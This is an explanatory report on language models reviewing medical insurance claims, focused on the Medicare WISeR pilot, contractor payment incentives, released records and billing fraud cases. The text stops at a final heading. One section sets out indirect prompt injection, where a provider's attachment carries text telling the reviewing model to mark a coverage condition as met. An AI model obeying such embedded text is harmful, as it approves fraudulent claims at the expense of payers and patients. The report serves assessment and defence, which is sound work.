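# Manipulated documents and opaque denials when language models review medical insurance claims

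## How claims are decided and what language models do

Health insurers and public programmes such as Medicare, known as payers, decide whether to pay for a treatment by checking whether the patient's coverage includes it and whether the patient needs it. They may do this before or after the treatment. The doctor, hospital or supplier that asks for approval or sends the bill is the provider. Payers have long used software for the simplest checks. Some now also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the medical records that come with a request and extract facts from them or recommend a decision.

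A model in that position, called a reviewing model here, can be steered toward payment by a file a provider sends, or it can leave a patient with a denial that nobody can explain or contest. Judging either failure requires some understanding of how a payer reaches a decision and which software does each part of the work.

Coverage decisions are usually named by when they happen. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, defines prior authorization as the payer's decision before treatment on whether it will cover a service. Claims adjudication, which KFF calls claims review, is the decision after treatment on whether and how much to pay. Concurrent review happens during care, such as a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. All three are called utilization review when the question is medical necessity. The scope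 of that term matters legally. Definitions differ between state and federal rules, and KFF notes that state laws on AI in utilization review do not necessarily apply to denials on other grounds, such as a plan's exclusion of the service.

### One request, from submission to appeal

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman in Ohio still has back pain after two operations. Her surgeon wants to implant a spinal cord stimulator, a device that sends electrical pulses to the spinal cord to dull pain. She has Original Medicare, in which the federal government pays providers directly, not through a private insurer. Ohio is one of six states in a test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which runs from 2026 to 2031. Under WISeR, technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of services, including spinal cord stimulators. The steps in this example come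 from the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (March 2026 edition), a manual from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

The surgeon's office fills in a form with the patient's Medicare number, the surgeon's and hospital's identifiers, a procedure code, a diagnosis code, the place of service and the number of units. It attaches a letter from the surgeon arguing that the patient needs the device, about forty pages of clinic notes, and a scan report. The office can send the request to the technology company for its state or to the Medicare Administrative Contractor, the private firm that processes Medicare claims in the region. The contractor then forwards the request to the technology company.

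If the Medicare number is missing or wrong, the company dismisses the request without looking at medical need. Otherwise it compares the file with Medicare's coverage rule and typically answers within three calendar days, or two if delay would endanger the patient. It either approves the request with a "provisional affirmation", meaning that a later claim will probably meet the rules, or denies it with a "non-affirmation", meaning that the claim probably will not.

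Denials get more human review than approvals. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial before the company issues it. For the process as a whole, CMS asks for trained clinicians only "as applicable", and it says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Automatic approvals, which go out without a person reading the file, are good for patients with sound requests, but they are also what the author of a manipulated file wants.

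If the company denies the request, it must send the surgeon a notice, with a copy to the patient, that details what was missing or noncompliant and explains how to resubmit. Much of the wording is standard. For example, one entry for a knee procedure in CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) consists of a code, a statement that the imaging records are insufficient to support medical necessity, and citations to the statute and the coverage rule. The surgeon can resubmit with more evidence as many times as she likes, and can ask for a peer-to-peer review, which is a conversation with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

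The surgeon cannot appeal yet. Under Medicare's rules, a denied prior authorization request is not a decision on a claim, so it carries no appeal rights. Those arise only if she operates, bills for the operation and has the claim denied, which will happen automatically with a non-affirmation on file. Before operating, she should give the patient a written warning that Medicare will probably not pay. Few people will take on an operation of that cost to gain a right of appeal, so in practice the main remedy is resubmission. Under private coverage, by contrast, a patient can appeal a denial within the plan and then, as KFF describes, take it to an external review by a body independent of the plan.

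The surgeon can also skip prior authorization and operate first. The contractor then suspends her claim and passes it to the same technology company, which asks for the records. If she does not send them within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim. Once the file is complete, the company has three days to report its decision, and the contractor pays or denies the claim. The same coverage rule applies, but the patient has already had the operation, so the decision determines who pays for it. The file can also now include a record of the surgery itself. If the surgeon gets approval before operating, Medicare will probably pay the claim, and the claim has some protection from later audits, though CMS can still audit it if it suspects fraud.

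The insurer's decision on the implant determines whether it pays for the anaesthesia, the device and the facility as well as the surgeon's fee, so the whole bill depends on a single reading of the file.

### Codes, attachments and free text

The law treats the form and the three documents separately. HHS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), a rule from the federal health department, defines "attachment information" as documentation that helps a health plan decide about care and that the standard claim does not contain. This definition covers only claims, but the letter, notes and scan report serve the same purpose in a prior authorization request, so "attachment" is a convenient word for them in both settings.

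Codes alone are not enough to decide the stimulator request. CMS's *Electrical Nerve Stimulators*, the national coverage rule in force since 1995, allows payment only if the device is a late resort for chronic intractable pain and other treatments have failed or would not suit the patient. A multidisciplinary team must have screened her, both psychologically and physically, and a temporary electrode must have relieved her pain before the permanent one is implanted. Under the WISeR guide, this trial should show a 50% reduction in pain and some recovery of function, and the file should explain why the surgeon cannot place the leads through a needle. In the invented case, the scan report is relevant to this last point because it shows metal hardware from the earlier operations. CMS says WISeR leaves coverage criteria unchanged, but the 50% figure does not appear in the 1995 rule, so a patient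 with 40% relief could argue that she still meets the national criteria.

No procedure or diagnosis code records whether physical therapy failed or how much a trial electrode helped. Those facts are in clinicians' written notes, often recorded for other purposes and in no fixed order. Until recently, only a nurse or doctor reviewing for the payer could extract them, which meant reading forty pages. Language models are attractive for this work. In the Stanford University policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) describe extracting straightforward information from health records and comparing requests with coverage rules as a good use of AI, so that medical reviewers can spend their time on harder cases.

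The documents often arrive in forms that are hard for any reader to use. HHS says attachments are still exchanged largely manually, by fax, mail or upload to a web portal. Its rule requires a standard electronic format for claims attachments by May 2028 but leaves out prior authorization, after many commenters objected that the industry was not ready. The new format has a machine-readable header that identifies the patient, the provider and the type of document, but the body may still be a PDF, a Word file, plain text or a scanned image.

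Insurers lack direct access to medical records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff at hospitals and doctors' offices often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Providers have their own AI tools for preparing documentation, including "ambient scribes" that turn a recorded visit into a note. An insurer's model may well be reviewing text that another model drafted.

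### Three kinds of software

Public debate about "AI denials" groups together programs that work in quite different ways. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% reported using "AI or machine learning", but that figure alone doesn't separate predictive tools from language models. The difference matters to anyone securing or auditing a system because it determines what an attacker can do to it.

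The oldest kind of program applies rules to codes. For the stimulator request, it would check that the Medicare number is valid, that the procedure is on the WISeR list and that the rule permits the diagnosis code. Payers have used such decision trees for years, and PxDx, the Cigna program at issue in one lawsuit over denials, matched codes in this way. A program of this kind never receives the surgeon's letter, so the letter's wording can't affect the result, though a false code can.

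A second group of programs makes statistical predictions. A developer fits a model to past cases, and the model then uses features such as age, diagnosis and previous care to estimate, for example, how long a new patient will need a rehabilitation bed or how the payer would have decided similar claims in the past. nH Predict, the tool in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, is of this type. False inputs will shift the estimate, but a number in a data field cannot change the program's task. The typical weakness of these models is opacity. Mello and colleagues write that they offer little information about what drove a particular result, which makes the result hard to challenge as unreasonable. They also miss whatever the data omit. Stanford Health Policy gives the example of tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital but rarely have data on who could help at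 home.

Language models read the documents themselves and can write a summary, a list of treatments the patient has tried, a finding on each coverage condition, a recommendation, or a draft of the denial letter. Of the three kinds, only language models can follow instructions written in a document.

A real product may combine all of them, in which case the distinction applies to each component. Suppose a language model reads the clinic notes and fills in a field for "trial successful", and a plain rule approves any request where that field is yes. Someone can still manipulate the decision through the notes, even though the rule itself is sound. An auditor who is told that "a deterministic rules engine makes the decision" should ask where the engine gets its inputs.

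### Why a document can instruct a language model

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because of how a language model processes text. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. For the stimulator request, the payer's software would assemble one long sequence, starting with the developer's instructions, perhaps to list the treatments tried and report the result of the trial electrode. The coverage rule would come next, then the text of the letter, the notes and the scan report. Developers can label the parts, and training can teach a model to give the developer's instructions priority, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to follow those instructions and treat everything else only as evidence.

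Databases can prevent the equivalent problem by reserving a slot in a query for data. The database will not run anything a user types there as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such slot and may never have one. Marking untrusted text, training the model and scanning for suspicious passages can all make an attack less likely to work, but he argues that none of them removes the risk. A payer should therefore plan for the risk that remains.

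The attacker needs no access to the payer's computers. In this variant, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection, someone writes a text and waits for the system to process it. David C uses the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an instruction to the software that screens it. Medical claims have the same structure, except that payers require providers to send documents. The instruction may be hidden text, which software extracts from a file but a human reader does not see. If nobody opens the file, a visible sentence works equally well.

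### Injected instructions, fabricated records and slanted accounts

Suppose that the patient's trial electrode reduced her pain by only 20%, and that someone wants the request approved anyway.

One way is to leave the clinic notes unchanged and add an injected instruction, a passage that tells the reviewing model to report the condition as met. The medical facts in the file stay true, and a person who read the notes would find the 20% and refuse the claim, so the attack works only on the model.

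Another way is to send a fabricated record, a medical document whose contents are false, such as a trial report showing 60% relief. AI or a clerk with a word processor may have produced it. The model can work exactly as intended and still recommend payment, and a clinician reading the same page would probably agree. Protection against prompt injection doesn't stop this, but evidence from outside the file helps, such as the separate bill that a real trial would normally have generated.

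The surgeon could also write a slanted letter in which every sentence is true. The letter might report the best day of the trial but not the average, or say that physical therapy "did not resolve" the pain without mentioning that the patient went only twice. A check of the file's authenticity would find nothing, because the letter contains no inserted instructions or false pages. A careful reader might notice the slant if the full notes were sent. Some slant is normal because the letter is meant to argue for the patient, and deciding where advocacy becomes deception is a matter more for clinicians and courts than for software. The letter is also meant to ask for approval, so a detector that reacts to every such request will flag honest surgeons.

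### The two failures

The first failure is a payment won by manipulation, which the payer would not have approved had it known what the true and complete record shows. Injected instructions and fabricated records that succeed clearly fit this definition, but slanted accounts fit it only sometimes. Such payments can harm patients as well as payers. CMS lists implanted nerve stimulators among the expensive services that some providers have supplied to patients who may not benefit, and those who do not benefit have had needless spinal surgery.

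The second is a denial that nobody can explain or contest. Imagine that the patient's trial went well but the psychological evaluation is on a badly scanned page. The reviewing model misses it and writes in its summary that the file has none. A clinician reads the summary, agrees, and signs the denial. If the payer names the missing evaluation in the notice, the surgeon can resend the page and the error causes a delay of a week or two. If the payer writes only that the file does not support medical necessity, she has to guess what is missing. Formally a human made this decision, but the clinician never had the evidence that would have changed it. Mello and colleagues warn that a summary prepared by AI can also give the reviewer a preconceived notion of the right answer. A payer can explain a denial if it can point to the coverage condition, the passage in the record (or its absence) and the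 person who judged whether the record met the condition.

Measures against manipulated documents can make denials more opaque. A payer worried about manipulation may have software set aside any file that looks odd, including a genuine clinic note degraded by repeated faxing. If the payer then denies the claim, the recorded reason is that a program flagged the document, and a surgeon cannot answer that with medical evidence.

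## Finding out which systems are in use and what they decide

No one can test whether a file steers a reviewing model, or whether a payer can explain a denial, without first finding out which model reads the file and what happens to its output. A payer may license text-recognition software from one company and a model from another, hire clinical reviewers from a third, and call all of it "AI-assisted review".

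The most reliable method is to pick a request the payer has already decided and follow it from arrival to payment. An assessor should then be able to answer five questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which software opens the attachments? | A diagram of the route, with the supplier and version of every component, including fax servers, text recognition and portals |
| Does each component extract facts, recommend or decide? | Stored outputs for a sample of cases, next to the original files and the final decisions |
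| Which outcomes can occur without a person? | Counts of approvals, denials, dismissals and exemptions, split by whether anyone opened the file |
| Who earns money from which outcome? | The supplier's contract, with its bonuses, penalties and repayments |
| Who can change the model, its instructions or its thresholds? | A log of changes, with dates and names |

The inventory should include text recognition software, even if nobody at the payer thinks of it as AI, because the model may receive only the text that this software produced from a fax. The meaning of "reviewed" in a log also needs checking, because the entry may be the same whether a clinician opened forty pages of notes or saw a one-paragraph summary.

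Some of these questions have official precedents. CMS recruited technology companies for its Medicare test through the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which told applicants to describe the algorithms they planned to use and the data behind them. It also asked how they would "verify, validate, secure and regulate" their software and manage the adverse effects of automation. Those are good opening questions, but a company can answer them all with a well-written essay, so an assessor should also ask for files and logs.

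In a June letter, members of Congress asked CMS for a list of figures that is a useful template for outcome data (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They wanted the number of requests approved, denied and dismissed in each state, the top five reasons for dismissal, and the appeal rate. They also wanted medians and percentiles for waiting times, with the contractor's decision time separate from the time taken to issue the tracking number that goes on the claim. Percentiles matter because an average can look good even when some patients waited for weeks.

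### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys show that AI is common among insurers but don't answer any of the five questions. In its request for applications, CMS cites a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state insurance regulators. In that survey, 92% of respondents used, planned to use, or planned to explore AI or machine learning. The 84% in KFF's brief appears to come from the same survey and counts only insurers already using AI or machine learning.

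Even the narrower figure covers many kinds of systems. An insurer could truthfully report "use" if a statistical model scores bills for fraud, a chatbot answers members' questions, or a language model reads surgeons' letters and drafts denials. Only the last of these exposes the insurer to prompt injection through an attachment.

In the survey, 83% of respondents were working with outside companies to build AI into their operations, a less quoted result that may matter more to an assessor. Suppliers to those insurers probably hold much of the evidence in the table above. If the contract gives the insurer no right to see the model's stored outputs or to be told about a change of model, its security lead may be unable to complete the inventory. CMS counted more than 30 companies that sell such technology for utilization review and for managing providers' billing. An assessor should ask whether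 a supplier serves both insurers and providers, because a company that helps hospitals get paid has a conflict of interest when it also reviews their requests.

Claims about products need the same care. CMS cites a pilot in which Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts used an "AI-enabled" tool for hip and knee procedures and reported processing 88% of requests in real time, which implies that a very large share were decided without a person. But the insurer announced the result in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and CMS's summary does not indicate that a language model was involved or how many of the 88% were approvals.

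Product names don't show whether a system uses a language model either. Genzeon, which reviews requests for Medicare in New Jersey, tells providers there to submit files through a portal called HIP One. An assessor can learn from this where the attachment goes, but not whether a language model reads it. CMS requires its contractors to use "enhanced technologies", but that term covers AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic", so a company could meet the requirement with a rules engine.

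### The WISeR pilot

WISeR, the test that the invented stimulator request went through, is the best-documented case of AI in coverage decisions, because CMS published its rules and a lawsuit brought out internal records. CMS justifies the test first by citing an estimate that about 25% of American health spending is waste. The agency also has evidence that prior authorization in general cuts spending. After Medicare began requiring it for certain outpatient services, half-yearly spending on five of them, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. CMS called the evidence for the technology itself "nascent".

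Each of the six states in the pilot has one contractor. WEDI (2025), an industry group for electronic health data, lists Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

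The first year covers 13 services, including epidural steroid injections, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS left out emergency care and services that only hospital inpatients receive. It looked for procedures with published coverage rules and a history of suspected waste, and favoured some because software could complete more of the approvals with less manual review. In a planning document from June 2025, the agency considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans in later years.

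A clinician must be involved in a denial but not in an approval. CMS's manual for the contractors, the *WISeR Participant Guide* (May 2026 edition), describes two other outcomes that an inventory could easily miss.

A contractor can dismiss a request for reasons that include a wrong Medicare number, incomplete billing information, or duplication of a request still under review. For the patient, the effect is much like a denial until the provider's office submits a new request. But dismissals aren't counted as denials, so a contractor could dismiss thousands of requests without raising its denial count.

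The other outcome is an exemption, which CMS also calls a "gold card". A provider qualifies by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% of them approved. Contractors may lower that threshold but not raise it. From July 2026, exempt providers skip both prior authorization and the review before payment. The exemption lasts at least a year. During that time, the contractor may ask for records on no more than ten claims, but it also receives the provider's claims data each month and may use other reasonable checks.

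Exemptions spare honest doctors much paperwork, but they also make successful manipulation more valuable. A provider who uses false files to get nine of ten requests approved is then rarely asked for files for a year or more. CMS screens the list of exempt providers through its anti-fraud centre, but a check for good standing will mostly catch providers already under suspicion.

### How a denial becomes revenue

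Medicare's regional contractors receive the cost of the reviews they do. WISeR contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare does not spend, and CMS sets out the calculation in its guide. It starts with a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state for an episode involving the service, excluding the patient's share. The agency subtracts a discount equal to the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because it would have saved that money anyway. The contractor gets 25% of the rest, multiplied by a factor that depends on its quality score:

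payment per denial = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The 25% figure comes from the current guide. EFF has quoted a share of "as much as 20 percent", and the difference may be because CMS amended the payment method in December 2025.

Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 stimulator requests in a quarter and denies 200. Providers get 60 of the denials reversed by resubmitting within 120 days or winning an appeal, so the contractor is paid for the other 140. With a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 3%, each payment is $10,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $2,425. The volumes and prices are invented, but the multipliers come from CMS.

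| Quality score | Multiplier | Effective share | Payment per denial | Total for 140 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | 25% | $2,425.00 | $339,500 |
| 60–84% | 95% | 23.75% | $2,303.75 | $322,525 |
| Below 60% | 90% | 22.5% | $2,182.50 | $305,550 |

The 5% or 10% reduction for poor quality is therefore relative to the contractor's share. The worst possible score costs this contractor $33,950. If CMS had meant percentage points, the share would have dropped from 25% to 15% and the contractor would have lost $135,800. A contractor with the lowest score could recover the whole penalty with 16 more denials that nobody reverses, out of 1,000 requests.

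CMS argues in its FAQ that the design discourages wrongful denials. Contractors bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and they earn only one payment per patient for the same service and provider within 120 days. CMS takes back the payment after a successful appeal, audits decisions against the coverage rules, and can expel a contractor with a high error rate. These restraints would soon penalize a contractor that denied everything.

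The formula still pays the same for a wrong denial as for a correct one if the provider gives up. Repayment depends on a successful appeal, and in Original Medicare the operation has to go ahead before anyone can appeal. An audit could find a wrong denial that nobody contested, but it would affect pay through the same quality score, which can reduce pay by at most a tenth. The threat of expulsion or withheld payments probably deters bad denials more than the multiplier does.

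The same arithmetic applies to manipulated files. If a fabricated record wins approval for one of these implants, Medicare pays about $10,000, while the contractor loses at most the $2,425 that a denial might have earned. The contractor therefore has a reason to look for false records, but its stake is about a quarter of Medicare's, and it pays for the clinician's time. Accuracy audits also cover approvals, which adds some pressure. A private insurer should do the same calculation for its own suppliers, including any that charge a flat fee per decision and gain most from speed.

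### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages on September 8 (*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen, 2026) and more than 800 others on October 27 (*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). EFF is a critic of the pilot and chose what to highlight, but the documents are mostly CMS's letters, contractors' status reports and complaints from doctors' offices.

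EFF found that contractors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests in the first months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, according to Hanson's *Newsweek* report *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026). CMS also ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

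The contractors did not cause every delay. The 72-hour limit applies only to their own work, and a request that arrives through the regional Medicare contractor takes longer. Medicare's claims system takes another 24 to 36 hours to generate a tracking number, and one Ohio office complained of waiting more than a month and a half for it. An investigator needs to know which company's system caused a delay before blaming the model.

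Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These numbers don't establish that the denials were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and many offices were new to the paperwork, so the high denial rate could reflect weak or incomplete requests as well as bad reviewing. Finding out would require checking a sample of files against the coverage rules. On March 17, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following its guidance.

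The same letter mentioned blank or incomplete decision letters. By February 27, CMS had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to providers or patients in Arizona. A surgeon who receives a blank page gets neither the reasons nor the instructions that the rules require. The problems CMS described were in producing and sending letters, so even if a model cites its evidence well, the surgeon never sees the explanation if a later program drops it.

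In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully functional and that it had not finished testing it. It blamed changing requirements and a lack of time to test with providers. The company said it would approve every request until the software was ready, and that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. Its portal, due on January 5, was still not working when an extension ran out on February 5. CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments. Some features were still unfinished in April.

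Innovaccer would have earned nothing from approvals, so the plan doesn't fit a contractor that denies whatever it can, but it is still a security problem. While such a policy lasts, a false record succeeds as easily as a true one, and nobody needs to manipulate anything. The approvals could also have later effects if they count towards the 90% that earns a provider an exemption. EFF's account shows that the plan existed but not how long Innovaccer followed it, and the long waits that Ohio offices reported in March suggest that approval was not always quick. An auditor should ask every payer what its system does when the model is unavailable, and whether anyone later checks the decisions from that period.

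The evidence on patients comes mostly from complaints and a small survey. In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they once completed in about two weeks. Ohio doctors wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had long driven two and a half hours each way for an epidural. This year the clinic told him on arrival that he needed approval first, so he had to make the trip again. These accounts give good evidence of delays, but, as Hanson notes, the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

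The released files contain written replies from two of the four contractors that received letters, Genzeon and Zyter, but none from Virtix or Innovaccer. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process". It reported meeting the program's deadlines as of February 28. All the letters date from the first three months, so they are better evidence about a rushed launch than about the system in December 2026.

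### The dispute in Washington

CMS presents WISeR as a faster way of applying existing rules. But in May 2026, Hanson reports, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the technology companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted that document to Congress before it took effect. The GAO's reading is useful for an inventory because the company's answer is the decision that counts. The regional contractor formally pays or denies the claim, but it denies automatically when the company has refused the request.

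Opposition in Congress has crossed party lines in the House but not in the Senate. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) presents the approval as a sign of lawmakers' concern over delayed care. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, on party lines, against taking up a repeal resolution from the Democratic senator Ron Wyden (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

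The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the WISeR pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Ending the pilot would not take the software out of use, because CMS looked for companies that already managed prior authorization for other payers, including private Medicare plans, and those payers would remain customers.

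### What is still unknown about the models

Despite these documents, the public knows little about the AI itself. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the contractors' technology for accuracy, bias or invented output, and wrote in September that little was known about the systems. The October release may help, because the index on EFF's case page includes the applications of 66 companies, among them the six winners, and the form required each company to describe its algorithms. But those applications date from July 2025 at the latest, so they describe what a company planned, which may differ from what it runs now.

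There is no sign of a published test against manipulated documents. CMS's guide and its request for applications set many security requirements, covering federal standards for information systems, medical privacy law and the reporting of breaches within an hour. These rules protect data from people who should not have access to it. Access controls would not stop a provider from uploading a misleading PDF, because the provider is allowed to use the portal and supplies a valid Medicare number. CMS also expects contractors to test their connections to Medicare's systems before going live, but those tests check whether a file arrives, not how it affects the model that reads it. Neither document asks for a trial with files built to mislead the software, and EFF's index lists no results from one. CMS or a contractor may have run such a trial privately. A regulator could ask each company which models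 read attachments, and request the results of any test in which the attachment was false or contained instructions.

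## Billing fraud patterns and who gains from them

To test a reviewing model against false attachments, testers need some idea of who sends them and what they contain. The best public evidence comes from criminal charges and civil settlements, many of which the US Justice Department announces together each summer in a national "takedown". The 2025 round involved 324 defendants and $14.6 billion in intended losses, according to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). The 2026 round involved 455 defendants and more than $6.5 billion in false claims, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). Most of these cases are unproven, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

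Those totals are mostly amounts billed. The amounts paid can be far less, as the figures in the Justice Department's *Case Summaries* (2026) and the 2025 announcement show.

| Alleged scheme | Billed | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment never supplied, two Florida companies | $3.76 billion | $5.7 million | 0.2% |
| Catheters billed with stolen identities (Operation Gold Rush) | $10.6 billion | about $941 million | 9% |
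| Skin grafts, a nurse practitioner with four clinics | $906 million | $297 million | 33% |
| Unnecessary prescriptions, a California pharmacy | $269 million | $179 million | 66% |
| Therapy never given, Illinois | $92 million | $75 million | 81% |
| Hospice care, Los Angeles | $27.7 million | $26.9 million | 97% |

The last column is only a rough guide to how much fraud payers caught, because Medicare pays its own rates, not the billed price. In Gold Rush, Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion of the $10.6 billion billed before the government stepped in. Even so, companies that suddenly billed billions stood out in the claims data, while the hospices and the therapy company collected most of what they billed.

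### Who profits from an approval

Several people besides the treating doctor may profit from billing fraud. One example involves amniotic allografts, patches of donated birth tissue that clinicians place on wounds. WISeR reviews such skin substitutes in some regions. Prosecutors in Arizona allege that one company bought grafts from tissue banks, relabelled them and sold them for up to $1,450 per square centimetre. The company allegedly paid about 40% of that in kickbacks to marketers and clinicians, or $500 to $600 per square centimetre. For a wound of 20 square centimetres, that would be $10,000 to $12,000 per application. Because the kickbacks rise with the size of the graft, they give recipients a reason to overstate the size of a wound, and prosecutors also allege that grafts were far larger than the wounds they covered.

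Some people earn money only when a claim succeeds. In a Massachusetts case, a man allegedly paid telemarketers for each brace order that Medicare approved. He and others allegedly used the patients' medical information to prepare documents that made it look as if clinicians had prescribed the braces. Medicare paid $2.6 million of the $5.1 million billed. WISeR contractors have the opposite incentive because their income comes from denials.

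Prosecutors have charged billers, sales representatives and an office manager as well as doctors and nurses, and a valid clinician's name on a file doesn't mean the clinician has seen it. A payer should therefore find out who prepares and uploads a provider's attachments.

### Care that nobody gave

In the Illinois case, the founder of ODA Solutions allegedly directed others to create fake medical records for counselling that never took place, including for patients who had died. The charges appear in the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois' *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (2026). The national announcement seems to cover the same scheme, though it puts the sum at $67 million. According to that announcement, the defendant billed for 500 or more hours of therapy a day, more than the staff could have delivered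 working around the clock, and some patients were in hospital elsewhere on the days billed.

An attachment would not normally mention the patient's hospital stay or date of death. A note for an invented therapy session can include a date, a complaint, a plan and a signature, with nothing to show a model reading it alone that the session never took place. If the model could compare all of a provider's notes, it might find the same sentences under different patients' names, or one therapist in two sessions at once. The hospital stay is in another provider's claims, and the date of death is in the payer's enrolment data. Simple rules can check both before any model reads the note.

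The Los Angeles hospice case shows how a provider may adapt to such checks. Hospices are for dying patients, so one that discharges many of them alive attracts suspicion. The owner allegedly worried about his live-discharge rate and paid a funeral home employee $1,000 to $3,000 for the details of each recently deceased person. He then billed for a few days of care before each death and created back-dated records of physician visits. If the allegation is true, each record supported a claim, and together they made the hospice's death rate look normal.

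### Costlier codes and split bills

Upcoding involves a real patient and usually a real visit, which makes it harder to see in claims data. Vohra Wound Physicians, which treats wounds in nursing homes, and its owner agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million to settle civil allegations of overbilling, according to the health department inspector general's notice *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* (HHS-OIG, 2025). The dispute was about debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound. Medicare pays more when a clinician cuts the tissue away surgically than when they use gentler methods. According to the Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*, the company allegedly programmed its software to bill for surgical debridement regardless of what the doctor had done, and to create false documentation to support the bills.

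A language model is good at spotting an ordinary mismatch between a bill and a note, such as a bill for cutting away tissue when the note describes only rinsing the wound. The alleged Vohra design would have defeated that check, because one program produced both the bill and the supporting text. A reviewer with hundreds of the company's files might still notice that its doctors never seemed to do the cheaper procedure. To check a single patient's claim, the payer would need records the company didn't write, such as the nursing home's notes.

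Upcoding can also be a crime. Mona Ghosh, an Illinois doctor, pleaded guilty to health care fraud and received a ten-year prison sentence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois physician sentenced to 10 years in prison for billing fraud*. She had overstated the length and complexity of visits and had also billed for services that patients never received. The article gives no separate sum for the upcoding.

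A bill can also describe a different procedure from the one performed. In a South Dakota civil complaint, the government alleges that NeuroSolutions 100 billed Medicare for surgically implanting nerve stimulators when it had supplied temporary acupuncture devices, which staff stuck behind the ear or attached with needles. Medicare paid more than $547,000 on $1.1 million of claims. A real implant normally produces an operation note, an anaesthesia record and a bill from the facility. A model could report that the operation note and anaesthesia record were missing from the file, but only the payer's claims system could show whether the facility had billed.

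"Unbundling", or splitting one service into several bills, works because payers often set one price for a procedure and the routine work around it. Neither national announcement describes a prosecution for this, and the nearest documented case is again Vohra. Billers can add a marker called modifier 25 to a claim when a doctor does a significant, separate assessment on the same day as a procedure, so that Medicare pays for both. According to *Physician group, owner face false claims allegations* in Becker's ASC Review, the government's complaint alleged that Vohra's software added the marker automatically. The $45 million settlement also covered allegations about assessments that Medicare's rules did not allow the company to bill, but the public notice doesn't divide the sum between them.

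Rules software can catch pairs of codes that don't belong together, but modifier 25 marks a pair as legitimate, so someone has to read the note to see whether it describes a separate problem. A model can do that reading cheaply. However, it cannot tell whether the doctor assessed the problem or a template supplied the paragraph, and it will miss services split across two dates unless it also sees the earlier bill.

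### Unnecessary care with a record to match

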